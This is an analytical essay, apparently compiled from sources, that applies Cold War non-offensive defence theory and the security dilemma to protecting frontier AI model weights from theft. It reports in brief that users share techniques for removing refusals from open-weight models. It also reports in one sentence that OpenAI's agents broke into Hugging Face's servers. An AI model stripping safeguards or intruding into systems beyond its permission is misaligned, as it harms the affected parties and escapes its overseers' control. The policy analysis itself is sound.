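# Non-offensive defence and the security of frontier AI model weights

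## Model weights, theft and the security dilemma

European peace researchers developed the doctrine of non-offensive defence during the Cold War. Under it, a state arms itself so that it can repel an attack but cannot carry out a large one. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, face a similar problem. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want their model weights, and the measures needed to keep a determined state from getting them can look, from abroad, like preparation for a contest between states. No published work appears to apply the doctrine by name to AI developers, so whether it fits them has to be inferred from theory and related cases.

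### Why a copy of the weights is enough

The files hold model weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* defines as the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts and that represent a model's knowledge. A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. In symbols, the output is y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, f is the architecture (the fixed order of operations, a fairly short piece of code) and θ is the full set of weights.

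Training is the search for a good θ. The developer starts from random values, measures how badly the model predicts its training data, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times on thousands of chips. Running the finished model requires only f, θ and enough chips to do the multiplications.

This gap between the cost of making θ and the cost of using it makes weights worth stealing. The file contains the combined results of data, failed experiments, researchers' judgement and months of computing, so *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, treats weights as the end product of the whole investment. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary consumer drive. Anyone who copies the file gets the model's abilities, and the owner keeps them too, so nothing goes missing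 to reveal the theft.

A thief still needs specialised chips, and engineers who know how to run them, to serve a large model. The stolen copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer still has the people who can train its successor.

The thief does escape the developer's supervision. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News explains that it could do so partly because the models run on a closed system that the company oversees. A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, where the company can't monitor it. *AI Security Priorities* notes that many other safeguards sit in the weights themselves or in closely coupled layers, so they come with the stolen copy. But someone who holds the weights can alter them, and users of freely downloadable models already share techniques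 for removing a model's refusals.

### Distillation and open release

Someone can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, the subject of an advisory in September 2026, someone sends a model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The imitator needs chips and its own training run, and gets an approximation whose quality depends on which questions it asked. Securing the weights does not prevent a customer from doing this. Stopping it requires checks on accounts and patterns of use.

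Criminals also steal access to models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes "LLMjacking", in which hackers take over a company's paid access to a language model and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. The victim can end this by revoking the credentials, but there is no way to revoke a copied file.

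In an open release, the developer chooses to publish the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Moonshot does with its Kimi models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights and arguing that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use. CBS News gives an example from the same summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safety filters on advanced closed models had mistaken its reverse engineering for an attack.

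Open release also affects how much a thief gains by stealing weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), citing a 2025 estimate, says advanced open-weight models trail the proprietary frontier by only several months. *AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary who stole weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of months. If a rival can download a model nearly as good within months, stealing one for its general ability saves only those months. The larger figure makes more sense if the developer has withheld the model because of a particular ability, such as offensive hacking, or if open releases stop. A government that believes a theft would erase years of its lead will accept far more drastic protection than one that expects to lose months.

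### The public record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with government nominees on its advisory panel, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It adds that stolen weights would carry the same risks as open ones, possibly without the mitigations a developer prepares before a planned release. However, in March 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA online after Meta had shared the model with approved researchers.

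The record since then is less clear. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October 2026. The first began with unauthorised use of the company's internal credentials. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks confirmed that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Greig reports that investigators attributed it to a well-known criminal group with financial motives. In the second breach, on 24 October, intruders reached Fireworks' research machines through an outside cloud provider that hosted them, and ran their own program there.

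Accounts differ on what the intruders reached. Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" in the second breach. The Russian outlet Инк lists model weights among the compromised data, and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also says weights were affected. None of these reports identifies the models. Fireworks gives developers access to open models, so the files may have been customers' adapted versions of publicly available weights, though that is a guess. On the published facts, criminals reached model files at a hosting company, which is quite different from a foreign state stealing a frontier developer's best model.

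At least one of the two breaches came through a supplier. Red teamers (testers who attack a system to find its flaws) also got into Anthropic's internal Slack through third-party vulnerabilities, which thezvi's newsletter *AI #192* (October 2026) calls the scariest hack of its week. People discuss how to reach model weights on a chat system, even though the weights aren't stored there. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company names nation-states, insiders and job applicants with false identities among those who might gain access to its proprietary data, including its models. Companies about to go public list every risk they can identify, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely such a theft is.

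It is hard to say how reassuring the small number of known thefts is, because there would be few known cases if theft were rare, but also if it were skilful. A skilled thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, victims have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and intelligence services do not announce their successes.

### The security dilemma

Developers and governments therefore prepare against a threat they can barely measure, while a rival government watches them do it. This can create a "security dilemma", a term John Herz introduced in his 1950 article *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Because no higher authority guarantees their safety, states gather power so as not to depend on each other's goodwill. This makes other states feel less safe, so they gather power too, and all of them can end up worse off although none wanted a fight.

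The standard treatment is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argues that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. This leads to what he called the spiral model, in which two states that both want only security see each other's precautions as threats and respond with more precautions. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) presents the dilemma as an explanation of how states with fundamentally compatible goals still end up in competition and even at war.

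Jervis thought the spiral could be avoided. He drew on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. He argued that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, when exploiting the other side brings little gain, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Weight protection plausibly helps with the first two conditions, because a developer whose models are hard to steal loses less to a hostile rival, and the rival has less to gain from trying. But it could also make each side less likely to expect cooperation from the other.

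The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Jervis put this partly in terms of money, asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one, where posture means the arrangement of forces, organisations and plans rather than any single weapon. Together, these variables produce four situations.

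| | Observers cannot tell offence from defence | Observers can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence has the advantage** | The most dangerous case. Even a peaceful state needs forces that threaten others, and striking first pays. | Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, so a build-up gives warning. Aggression may still succeed. |
| **Defence has the advantage** | The dilemma persists in a milder form. One state's precautions alarm the others, but all can be fairly safe at once. | The most stable case. States can protect themselves without threatening anyone, and others can see it. |

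*AI Security Priorities* counts securing weights against the strongest adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security, which suggests that weight theft belongs for now in the top row, where attackers have the advantage. Better protection would move developers towards the bottom row, and on Jervis's reasoning that should calm a rivalry. The same agenda supports this conclusion by warning that a successful theft could make race dynamics worse.

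The contest between thief and guard, however, takes place within a larger one between states. Securing weights against theft is about as defensive as a measure can be, but a rival state also cares what the protected model can do. The table's columns depend on what that rival can see.

### How a security programme could alarm a rival

Suppose a developer finds traces of a foreign intrusion and starts a security programme. It moves its weights to an isolated data centre, stops publishing details of its architecture and takes staff with family in the rival country off sensitive work. It also hires a former signals-intelligence officer to run the programme and arrange regular threat briefings from the national cyber agency. Each of these steps is meant to protect the weights.

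A rival government sees a leading AI company become more secretive, shut out the rival country's nationals and open a channel to its own country's intelligence services. The company may fear theft, but it could also be working on a secret military programme or planning to get far ahead and stay there. A cautious government that cannot rule out the last two explanations will act on them by subsidising its own developers, buying more chips and telling its hackers to find out what the company is hiding. The company then detects the new intrusion attempts, takes them as confirmation that its security programme was needed, and tightens it further.

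The case is invented, but *AI Security Priorities* does propose protecting weights in hardware, and it gives several reasons. Such hardware could let governments use AI in highly sensitive national-security settings. It could also support international verification by helping countries make checkable commitments about where a model runs and who has access to it. A rival that knows only that the hardware exists cannot tell which of these purposes its owner has in mind.

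Jervis's own work suggests an objection to the whole approach. In a later article he asked whether the Cold War had been a security dilemma, and Gavin, in *Introduction*, a tribute to Jervis's work, recalls his surprise on realising that the answer was no. If the Cold War did not arise from misread precautions, the present rivalry over AI may not either. If two governments both want dominance, they have no misunderstanding to clear up, and a developer that makes its protection look harmless will reassure nobody. The effort is worth making only to the extent that some of the fear on each side is mistaken, or could become so.

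No direct trial has tested whether a developer can deny its weights to thieves without signalling a drive for dominance. Such a trial would need two comparable developers, only one of which kept its protection separate from racing and from intelligence work, and some way of learning how a rival government judged each. The available evidence is indirect. Military theory and formal models can specify what would make restraint believable, and engineering analysis can show how much of a security measure an outsider can observe. Past cases, from the Soviet Union's restructuring of its forces to the sharing of nuclear safeguards between rivals, show how governments reacted to real measures, although tanks and warheads are far easier to count than copies of a file. Official statements about AI security and studies of how people in rival countries read them are closest to the question, but what a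 government publishes about its fears may differ from what it believes.

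## The Cold War texts on non-offensive defence

Non-offensive defence began as a response to the military standoff in divided Germany, where NATO and the Warsaw Pact faced each other with large armoured forces. A war between them would probably have started there and might have turned nuclear. In books of 1976 and 1983, the West German researcher Horst Afheldt proposed a defence that could not be used to invade anyone. Bjørn Møller, a Danish peace researcher, belonged to the same school and wrote several of its most detailed accounts. In *Common Security and Non-Offensive Defence as Guidelines for Defence Planning* (1996), he says that Afheldt deserves the title of inventor more than anybody else, and claims credit only for the English name.

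### Afheldt's two principles

Afheldt started from the theory of stable nuclear deterrence. Deterrence between two nuclear powers is stable when each could suffer a first strike and still destroy the attacker, because neither then gains by firing first. It becomes unstable if one side builds missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles on the ground. The threatened side has to fire early or risk losing its weapons, and its opponent, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. Each power therefore has a selfish interest in not threatening the other's retaliatory force.

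Afheldt applied this reasoning to conventional armies and arrived at two principles. An army should pose no threat to its neighbour, who then has no motive to strike first. It should also offer no valuable target, so it should operate in very small units spread evenly across the country, where even a nuclear strike would destroy little. A few hundred infantry teams with anti-tank missiles, each staying in its own district, satisfy both principles. An armoured division near the border violates them because it could invade and is worth destroying, and in a crisis the commanders on both sides know this.

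Møller considers the no-threat principle more important and says the whole school started from it. The no-target principle transfers badly to model weights. Dispersal protects an army because each small unit is worth little, but every copy of a weights file is worth as much as the original, so spreading copies gives a thief more chances to steal the full weights. To follow Afheldt's principle, a developer would have to keep as few copies as possible instead of dispersing them.

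The political case came from the Palme Commission, an international group under the Swedish politician Olof Palme, whose 1982 report introduced the idea of "common security". A state that pursues common security plans for its adversary's safety as well as its own, as a way out of the security dilemma. The commission wrote that "security can be attained only by common action". Møller interprets this as self-interest, since a state that thinks ahead will consider how its rival will respond, though some readers took it as a call to sacrifice national interests for the common good. He sees non-offensive defence as common security applied to the armed forces.

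He concedes that the argument was strongest under nuclear stalemate, when neither side could hope to win outright. A great power that can decisively defeat a small neighbour, as China perhaps could defeat Vietnam, may well find security at the neighbour's expense. The same limit would apply to AI, because a government that expects a lead to bring lasting dominance has much less reason to care how safe its rivals feel.

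### Why no weapon is defensive in itself

The four chapters by Møller, Däniker and colleagues (1998) in *Non-Offensive Defence in the Middle East?* present one advocate, Møller, and three sceptics. Møller insists that no weapons are purely defensive, so a state cannot prove its peacefulness by buying only defensive ones. Attackers need anti-tank and air-defence weapons to protect their columns, and defenders need some tanks to throw invaders out. Even fortifications can help an attack, because they free soldiers who would otherwise have to guard the border. At the League of Nations' disarmament conference of 1932, governments proposed bans on "offensive weapons" and tended to apply that label to the categories in which their opponents were ahead.

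Møller quotes a set of scores from 1974 in which the US Army gave a tank 64 points for attack and 55 for defence, and an anti-tank weapon 27 and 46. If a state replaces each tank with two anti-tank weapons, its defence rises by 37 points per tank and its offence falls by 10, as the doctrine recommends. If it replaces each tank with three, its defence rises by 83 points, but its offence also rises, by 17. The scores leave out how weapons work in combination, so the calculation is only an illustration. Still, it shows how a state could buy only "defensive" weapons and leave its neighbour facing a stronger attacker.

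Møller therefore judges whole postures and strategies. He defines non-offensive defence as a strategy, expressed in a posture, that "maximizes defensive but minimizes offensive military options". An offensive posture is recognisable mainly by its long reach, since an attacker has to conquer distant ground while a defender fights at home. The threshold for long reach depends on geography. Israel's frontier lies less than 50 km from its main population centres, while the comparable distance in Russia is around 1,000 km. An older definition by Frank Barnaby and Egbert Boeker covers much more than equipment, including the war games an army plays and the textbooks in its academies.

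The line between offence and defence is clearer in strategy, where Møller draws it at the international border. Defenders may attack as fiercely as they like within their own territory and may chase an invader a short way across the border, but they may not advance further to force a surrender. Some advocates wanted forces for a counter-invasion, to use only if the other side attacked first. Møller rejects this because troops who could carry out a counter-invasion could also invade unprovoked, and a neighbour cannot tell which they are meant for. He also counts preventive war as offensive, however defensive the motive.

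A government can lie about its strategy more easily than it can make its military posture and exercises fit the lie. Møller argues that an army that never practises breaking through enemy lines probably doesn't plan to, and would almost certainly fail if it tried to improvise. In his view, the consistency of Soviet declarations, posture and manoeuvres convinced the West that Gorbachev had adopted non-offensive defence.

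Critics reply that whether something counts as offensive or defensive depends on who is judging. In a second article, *UN Military Demands and Non-Offensive Defensive Security Humanitarian Intervention and Peace Operations*, Møller (1996) proposes expert agreement as a more modest standard. He argues that, for a given region and period, experts would agree that one posture suits aggression better than another, and anyone can test that claim by asking them. European arms negotiators agreed on a short list of equipment that a surprise attack would require, including tanks, artillery and combat aircraft. It is unclear whether experts from rival countries would agree as readily about an AI company's posture.

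### Mutual defensive superiority

Arms negotiators during the Cold War usually aimed at balance, or roughly equal forces. Møller thought balance was neither enough for security nor necessary for it, because an army can lose to a surprise attack by an equal, while a well-prepared defender can manage with smaller forces. The Danish researcher Anders Boserup had made a similar case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1988. According to Science for Peace's summary, he argued that stability has little to do with parity and depends on each side being stronger in defence than in offence. He used the phrase "mutual defensive superiority" for this idea in the title of his chapter in *The Foundations of Defensive Defence* (Boserup and Neild, 1990).

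Møller writes the condition as two inequalities. If D stands for defensive strength and O for offensive strength, two states A and B are both safe when

D(A) > O(B) and D(B) > O(A).

Suppose A has a defence of 90 and an offence of 60, while B has a defence of 80 and an offence of 70. Neither could successfully attack the other, even though they are unequal in both categories. A then retrains and re-equips some of its forces, moving 30 units from defence to offence.

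| | A's defence against B's offence | B's defence against A's offence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before A's change** | 90 against 70 | 80 against 60 | Both are safe |
| **After A's change** | 60 against 70 | 80 against 90 | Neither is safe |

Although B has changed nothing, it now has two reasons to strike. A could defeat it, and A has also become weak enough for B to defeat. Each state's total strength is 150 both before and after the change, so an inspector who only added up forces would report parity both times. Safety doesn't require parity either, since in the original arrangement B could raise its offence to 85, for a total of 165, without endangering A.

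The example assumes that each state knows the other's numbers. At the start both have a margin of 20. If B's intelligence service could misjudge A's offence by 25 either way, B would have to allow for an offence of 85 against its own defence of 80, and it would not feel safe even though it was. So the margin has to cover what each side can't observe about the other, and a rival trying to assess what an AI company is doing in secret would need a very large one.

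Advocates had reasons to think that both states could meet the condition together. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz claimed in 1832 that defence is inherently the stronger form of combat. Boserup made the superiority of defence one of the premises of a theory of the state, in an essay that appeared in Spanish in *Guerra, Estado y paz* (Boserup, 2016). Soldiers have a rule of thumb that a prepared defender needs only a third of the attacker's strength to stop a breakthrough. Møller accepts this rule for single engagements, but not for whole campaigns or for battles in which the attacker achieves surprise.

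The condition is harder to meet when there are more than two states. Conetta (1995), an American supporter of the doctrine, warns in *Nonoffensive Defense and the Transformation of US Defense Posture* that when several states each try to balance against all the others, their armaments can grow without limit. If three states each have a defence of 90 and an offence of 60, each is safe against either of the others alone, but two acting together have a combined offence of 120 against the third's defence of 90. To be safe against every combination, all three would have to cut their offence below 45.

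### Designs for a defence that cannot invade

Afheldt's own design is a territorial web. Small units cover the entire country, each in an area it knows well, and an invader takes losses wherever he goes. No part of the web can move far, so the defender cannot use it to invade another country. However, it has trouble driving out an enemy who has already broken in.

The Study Group on Alternative Security Policy (SAS, from its German initials), a mainly German group, tried to fix this with a design it called the spider and the web. Its chairman, Lutz Unterseher, devised the model, and Møller was a member. As Conetta describes it, the web still covers the country, with light infantry, artillery, sensors, communications and supply depots. Its units find the invader, slow him down and give cover to the "spiders", a small number of tank and mechanised units. The spiders destroy or eject the invader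 and rescue parts of the web that get into trouble.

The spiders could in principle invade a neighbour, so the design makes them depend on the web. The web supplies them with fuel, ammunition, intelligence and covering fire anywhere in their own country. Beyond the border they have none of these, and their strength falls off sharply. Unterseher's rule was to separate the ability to move long distances from the ability to attack, so the units that can cross the country to reinforce a weak spot are light and have little striking power of their own.

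A model that runs only on its developer's secured machines partly resembles a spider tied to its web. The weights cannot leave those machines, but people anywhere can use the model over the internet, so its abilities do not weaken beyond the border as a tank's do.

Møller lists several other designs.

| Design | Arrangement | Effect on the ability to attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronghold** | Forces concentrate around the capital and other vital areas. Their fire channels an invader towards mobile units. | Much of the army stays tied to the places it protects. |
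| **Barrier** | Fortifications, obstacles or a zone of heavy fire run along the border. | Even with long-range missiles, the state lacks mobile ground forces to take and hold territory. |
| **Missing link** | The army leaves out a component that an invasion needs, such as bridging equipment or mobile air defence. | An advance stalls for want of the missing part. |
| **Disengagement** | Tanks withdraw from the border, and infantry with anti-tank weapons hold the vacated zone. | A surprise attack becomes difficult, because tanks entering the zone give warning. |
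| **Lower readiness** | Units rely on reservists, or keep ammunition apart from weapons. | An attack takes time to prepare, and the other side can use that time to mobilise. |

Disengagement and lower readiness delay an attack but leave the ability to attack in place. A government can reverse them within days or weeks, whereas an army that has never owned bridging equipment would need to buy it and train with it. The two measures are useful because the other side can see them being reversed.

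Møller cautions (in Møller and colleagues) that most of these designs were either suited to West Germany in particular or very abstract, and that applying them unchanged to another setting will produce absurd results. An AI company has no border or tanks, but it could borrow the reasoning behind the designs, especially the idea of deliberately leaving out something that an attack would need.

### Objections and replies

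Møller argues that an army can defend better after giving up its offensive forces, although the most obvious worry is that it would defend less well. Long-range transport, heavy armour and deep-strike systems are among the most expensive things an army buys, so a state that does without them can spend the savings on anti-tank and air-defence weapons. Defenders also have short supply lines and a friendly population, and they can train on the ground where they will fight. They can spread authority among many small commands, which makes the army harder to paralyse.

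Soldiers outside the peace research school were unconvinced. *Nonoffensive defense is overrated*, written at the US National Defense University and published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the doctrine's supporters as promising forces that could both reassure the neighbours and defeat an attack. Gustav Däniker, a retired major-general of the Swiss army, objects in more detail in his chapter of Møller and colleagues. He had studied the German proposals during the 1980s and discussed them with several of their designers, and he thought they relied on weapons that were years or even decades away. He also argues that a purely defensive army accepts that all the damage of a war will fall on its own territory. He cites Finland's defence against the Soviet Union in the Winter War, which he admires and calls "a kind of NOD", but Finland still lost considerable territory because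 it did not have the forces to counter-attack.

Part of this does not apply to Møller's version of the doctrine, which allows counter-attacks and keeps tanks for them. The two men agree more than they seem to. Däniker admits that Swiss strategy in the Cold War partly fitted Møller's definition, and Møller notes that Switzerland, which nobody regards as aggressive, had the most tank-heavy army in Europe. They still disagree about fighting beyond the border. Däniker wanted to be able to do so to some depth, and wanted any enemy to know that an attack on Switzerland would bring excessive losses. He also predicted that precise long-range weapons would make offence and defence harder to distinguish, since a defender could use them to hit vital targets far away. This is a serious problem for Møller, who treats long-range missiles as compatible with a defensive posture as long as no ground forces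 can follow them. His reasoning works if the threat is conquest, but much less well if it is destruction from a distance.

Helping other states is a harder problem. Møller calls it a real dilemma, because a state whose forces can fight only at home cannot rescue an ally or free a conquered country. Liberation may take more offensive strength than the original invasion, because the invader digs in and gains the advantages of defence. Møller proposes dividing the offensive force among several countries. One contributes aircraft carriers, another fighter-bombers and another logistics, so they can mount an invasion together but not alone. No single country is then a threat, because every contributor has something like a veto. Any of them can stop an unjust war by withholding its part, but it can also block a rescue this way.

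Conetta suggests sending light web units abroad to help defend a threatened country. They would need the host's consent and depend on its heavy forces, so they could not become an invading army. But they would be of little use once the host had fallen, as Kuwait did to Iraq in 1990. Conetta considers an embargo behind a defensive shield for such cases, but concedes that embargoes would first have to work better than they had. Däniker answered that a modern mechanised army had liberated Kuwait.

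No design for non-offensive defence fully protects small states from large neighbours. A large country needs long-range mobility to defend its own territory, and that mobility also lets it invade a small neighbour. Tying mobile forces to a defensive web at home reduces the danger, but Møller accepts that no restructuring on either side would enable the Baltic states to resist a determined Russian attack. Such countries can acquire nuclear weapons, join an alliance or rely on collective security, under which all members promise to help any victim of aggression. Møller prefers collective security, arguing that alliances tend to recreate the security dilemma between larger groups.

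Some designs could themselves start a war. Disengagement keeps tanks in the rear, away from the border. If a crisis breaks out, a frightened government will want to bring them forward to defend itself, and its opponent will see tanks heading for the border. Møller raises this danger and concludes, in what he admits is a counter-intuitive result, that the forces that could attack may have to stay near their battle positions at high readiness, while plainly defensive units can safely stand down in the rear. This avoids the alarming move forward, but it gives up most of the early warning that made disengagement attractive. The AI equivalent would be a security measure that looks harmless in calm times but alarming when introduced during a confrontation, which is a reason to adopt protection early.

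Other objections concern trust. Däniker thought the doctrine would work between states that already trusted each other, but would cause insecurity and fear without that trust. Ioannis Stivachtis, in the same volume, set four conditions for even considering it in the Middle East. All the states in the region would have to accept the military status quo, recognise one another, and have enough money and social cohesion to reorganise their defence, and outside powers would have to support the arrangement.

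Advocates wanted states to start changing their forces before they trusted each other. Some urged states to do this without asking for anything in return. Others preferred gradualism, in which a state makes a small unconditional cut, invites its rival to match it and promises to go further if the rival does. Møller also thought a defensive posture would help expose aggressors. A purely defensive improvement gives a peaceful neighbour no reason to arm, so a neighbour that arms in response reveals that the improvement obstructs its plans. This test works only if the neighbour can see that the improvement is defensive, because a peaceful neighbour that misreads it will arm too.

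Shmuel Limone, a retired Israeli colonel and analyst at the Ministry of Defence, proposed a compromise called "less offensive defence". Israel could shrink its forces, move them away from the borders, put more of them in reserve and let others verify these changes, but it would keep its mobility, technology and long-range strike capability. He added that giving up territory would make Israel rely more on long-range weapons, so a territorial concession could make its posture more threatening.

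Limone's proposal assumes that a partial move towards defence brings at least part of the benefit, and so does Møller when he calls the doctrine a matter of degree. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), a formal model that had not been peer reviewed, gives a reason to doubt this. Two states in the model choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then deter each other while arming lightly. As the offensive advantage grows, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so the worst outcomes lie somewhere in the middle. If that holds outside the model, two rivals who start from a strong offensive advantage and move only part of the way towards defence could end up worse off.

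## Can protecting a dual-use model be purely defensive?

Encrypting a weights file or keeping strangers out of the building that houses it does not harm anyone abroad, but the model itself can. A frontier model that can find flaws in its owner's software can also find them in a rival's, and good protection ensures that only the owner can use it for either purpose.

### Guarding an offensive capability

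Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, describe advanced AI as dual-use and mostly neutral between attack and defence. A pattern-recognition model can help a defender notice strange activity on a network, and it can help an attacker write malware that evades detection. They argue that whether a system mainly threatens or protects people depends on how its owners develop, deploy and control it. Møller thought much the same of tanks and anti-tank weapons. His remedy, judging the whole posture, also applies to AI, because a model's weights alone don't show whether it mainly threatens or protects people.

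Corsi and colleagues examine a model's effect on society as a whole and deliberately leave aside the contest between any two parties. By that measure, restricting access has mixed effects because it limits both misuse and people's ability to defend themselves with the model. A rival government is concerned more narrowly with whether the owner could use the model against it. Security that keeps criminals away from the weights may benefit everyone without making that government any less vulnerable to the owner.

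Møller's two inequalities require each state's defence to exceed the other's offence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that state A has a defence of 90 and that its best model brings its offence to 85. State B has no such model, and has a defence of 80 and an offence of 70.

| | A's defence against B's offence | B's defence against A's offence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its weights secure** | 90 against 70 | 80 against 85 | Only A is safe |
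| **B steals the model and gains 10 in both offence and defence** | 90 against 80 | 90 against 85 | Both are safe |
| **B steals the model and gains 25 in both** | 90 against 95 | 105 against 85 | Only B is safe |
| **A keeps its weights secure and cuts its offence to 75** | 90 against 70 | 80 against 75 | Both are safe |

Securing the weights changes neither A's offence nor its defence. It keeps B's offence and defence from rising, so B stays exposed if A's offence already exceeds B's defence. A theft could leave both states safe, but it could also put A in danger, and A can't know beforehand how much B would gain. Møller's doctrine favours the bottom row, where A keeps its weights secure and gives up some of what it could do with them.

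A cannot remove the offensive capability from the weights the way an army can move its tanks to the rear, because the same knowledge of software flaws serves both attack and defence. Most of the restraint has to apply to how the model is used: who may use it, which tools it can reach, and whether anyone plans and practises attacks with it. A foreign observer will find these things harder to check than the size of a data centre.

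### Where the analogy fails

An army that occupies a province takes it from the defender, who notices the loss and can fight to get it back. A thief who copies model weights leaves the owner with all of the model's offensive power, so the theft strengthens one side without weakening the other's forces. A territorial defence can also succeed in part, by losing 20 km and holding the rest. Weight protection can't partly succeed once a complete copy has left, so every layer of it has to take effect before then.

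The owner cannot undo the loss either. Møller's defenders keep tanks so that they can throw an invader out. The victim of a weight theft could only break into the thief's machines and delete the file, which would cross the line that the doctrine draws at the border. Even then, the victim would never know whether it had found every copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares releasing a dangerous model's weights to publishing a recipe for a biological weapon, which people can go on exploiting indefinitely.

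A data centre has a physical location, but intruders and customers can reach it from anywhere, so it has no real border. In *From Cyber War to Cyber Peace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) point out that because cyberspace is virtual, it undermines rules based on territorial borders or the location of military forces. Ownership of machines is probably the nearest substitute. Under this rule, a developer may work on its own systems and those of consenting partners, but crosses the border if it enters a rival's systems. The rule works fairly well for a security programme, but is of little help with the model itself, which people can use against targets in any country.

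Good weight security also means keeping few copies in few places, which creates the kind of valuable target that Afheldt wanted armies to avoid. Katzke and Futerman warn in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that extreme security probably requires centralisation, which would make a state's AI project more vulnerable to a single military attack. A government that fears both theft and bombing therefore has to accept more risk of one to reduce the risk of the other.

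### How hardening lengthens a lead

The dual-use objection becomes more concrete when it is put in months. Suppose that a developer's closest foreign rival is 12 months behind, and that stealing the weights would cut the gap to 1 month. If p is the chance of theft, L the lead without a theft and S the lead after one, the expected lead is

E = (1 − p) × L + p × S.

With a 50% chance of theft, E is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 1, or 6.5 months. If the developer hardens its systems until the chance falls to 10%, E rises to 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 1, or 10.9 months. For the rival, this is as bad as the developer gaining another 4.4 months of lead through research, although the developer has only improved its security. If the developer also limits its lead to 6 months, perhaps by delaying its next training run, E becomes 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1, or 5.5 months, which leaves the rival slightly better off than before the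 hardening.

| | Chance of theft | Lead without theft | Expected lead | Chance of a lead above 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak security** | 50% | 12 months | 6.5 months | 50% |
| **Hardened** | 10% | 12 months | 10.9 months | 90% |
| **Hardened, with the lead held to 6 months** | 10% | 6 months | 5.5 months | 0% |

The right-hand column matters if a lead brings decisive military power only beyond some threshold, set arbitrarily at 9 months in the table. A rival that fears this will care less about the average lead than about the chance that the developer's lead reaches the threshold. Hardening alone raises that chance from 50% to 90%, while adding the limit reduces it to zero.

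A limit of about 7.1 months, rather than 6, would be enough to compensate the rival, because it would bring the expected lead back to 6.5 months. Even so, a developer that cared only about its lead would have no reason to accept any limit. Combining better security with a limit suits a developer that fears theft for other reasons, such as the spread of a dangerous model to terrorists. The rival would also have to believe that the developer will keep to the limit, which is a separate problem.

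The example simplifies the problem in several ways. It assumes that the developer's security alone determines the chance of theft, but a rival that falls further behind will probably try harder to steal. It also assumes that the rival knows all three quantities. It includes only one developer on the leading side, but a company that limits its lead to 6 months does little for the rival if a competitor in the same country is 11 months ahead and has made no such commitment. It omits distillation and open release, which both shorten the gap without theft. If open models trail the frontier by only several months, a 12-month lead can exist only in abilities that nobody has released. The calculation also ignores how a stolen model becomes outdated. Most importantly, the example gives the rival no way to respond to a lead that it can neither steal nor match.

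### Security against terrorists but not superpowers

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of a company that supplies training data) would settle for less protection than a national security agency might want. They consider security that could keep out a rival superpower "implausible", because closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme focus and American companies would lose much of their talent. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies, and that many of their colleagues would have trouble passing a government security check. Expelling them all would drive them abroad, and the companies would have to move everyone else to an isolated site.

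Hendrycks and colleagues propose to defend weights against well-resourced terrorist organisations and against insiders who might leak a model out of conviction. Many of their measures are ordinary. Staff would log in with more than one form of identification and close the blinds during internal presentations, and only people who need the weights would have access to them. Governments would warn companies about hackers' methods, let them vet applicants more thoroughly, and require them to test their defences.

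They rank the dangers by how easily the people involved can be deterred. A superpower that steals a model has a great deal to lose by misusing it. If someone publishes the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction, terrorists can get them too, and they are far more likely than a superpower to use the model for that purpose.

The proposal is part of a wider theory that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that if one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals might start with espionage and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Each state expects this and is therefore deterred from trying. The theory depends on data centres remaining vulnerable, and they draw a parallel with the Anti-Ballistic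 Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences to keep deterrence stable. Even rumours that a state is fortifying its data centres could alarm its rivals, so Hendrycks and colleagues favour formal understandings against fortification. That argument is mainly about protection from sabotage. They oppose superpower-proof protection from theft chiefly on grounds of cost and feasibility, though they add that it would raise the risk of escalation.

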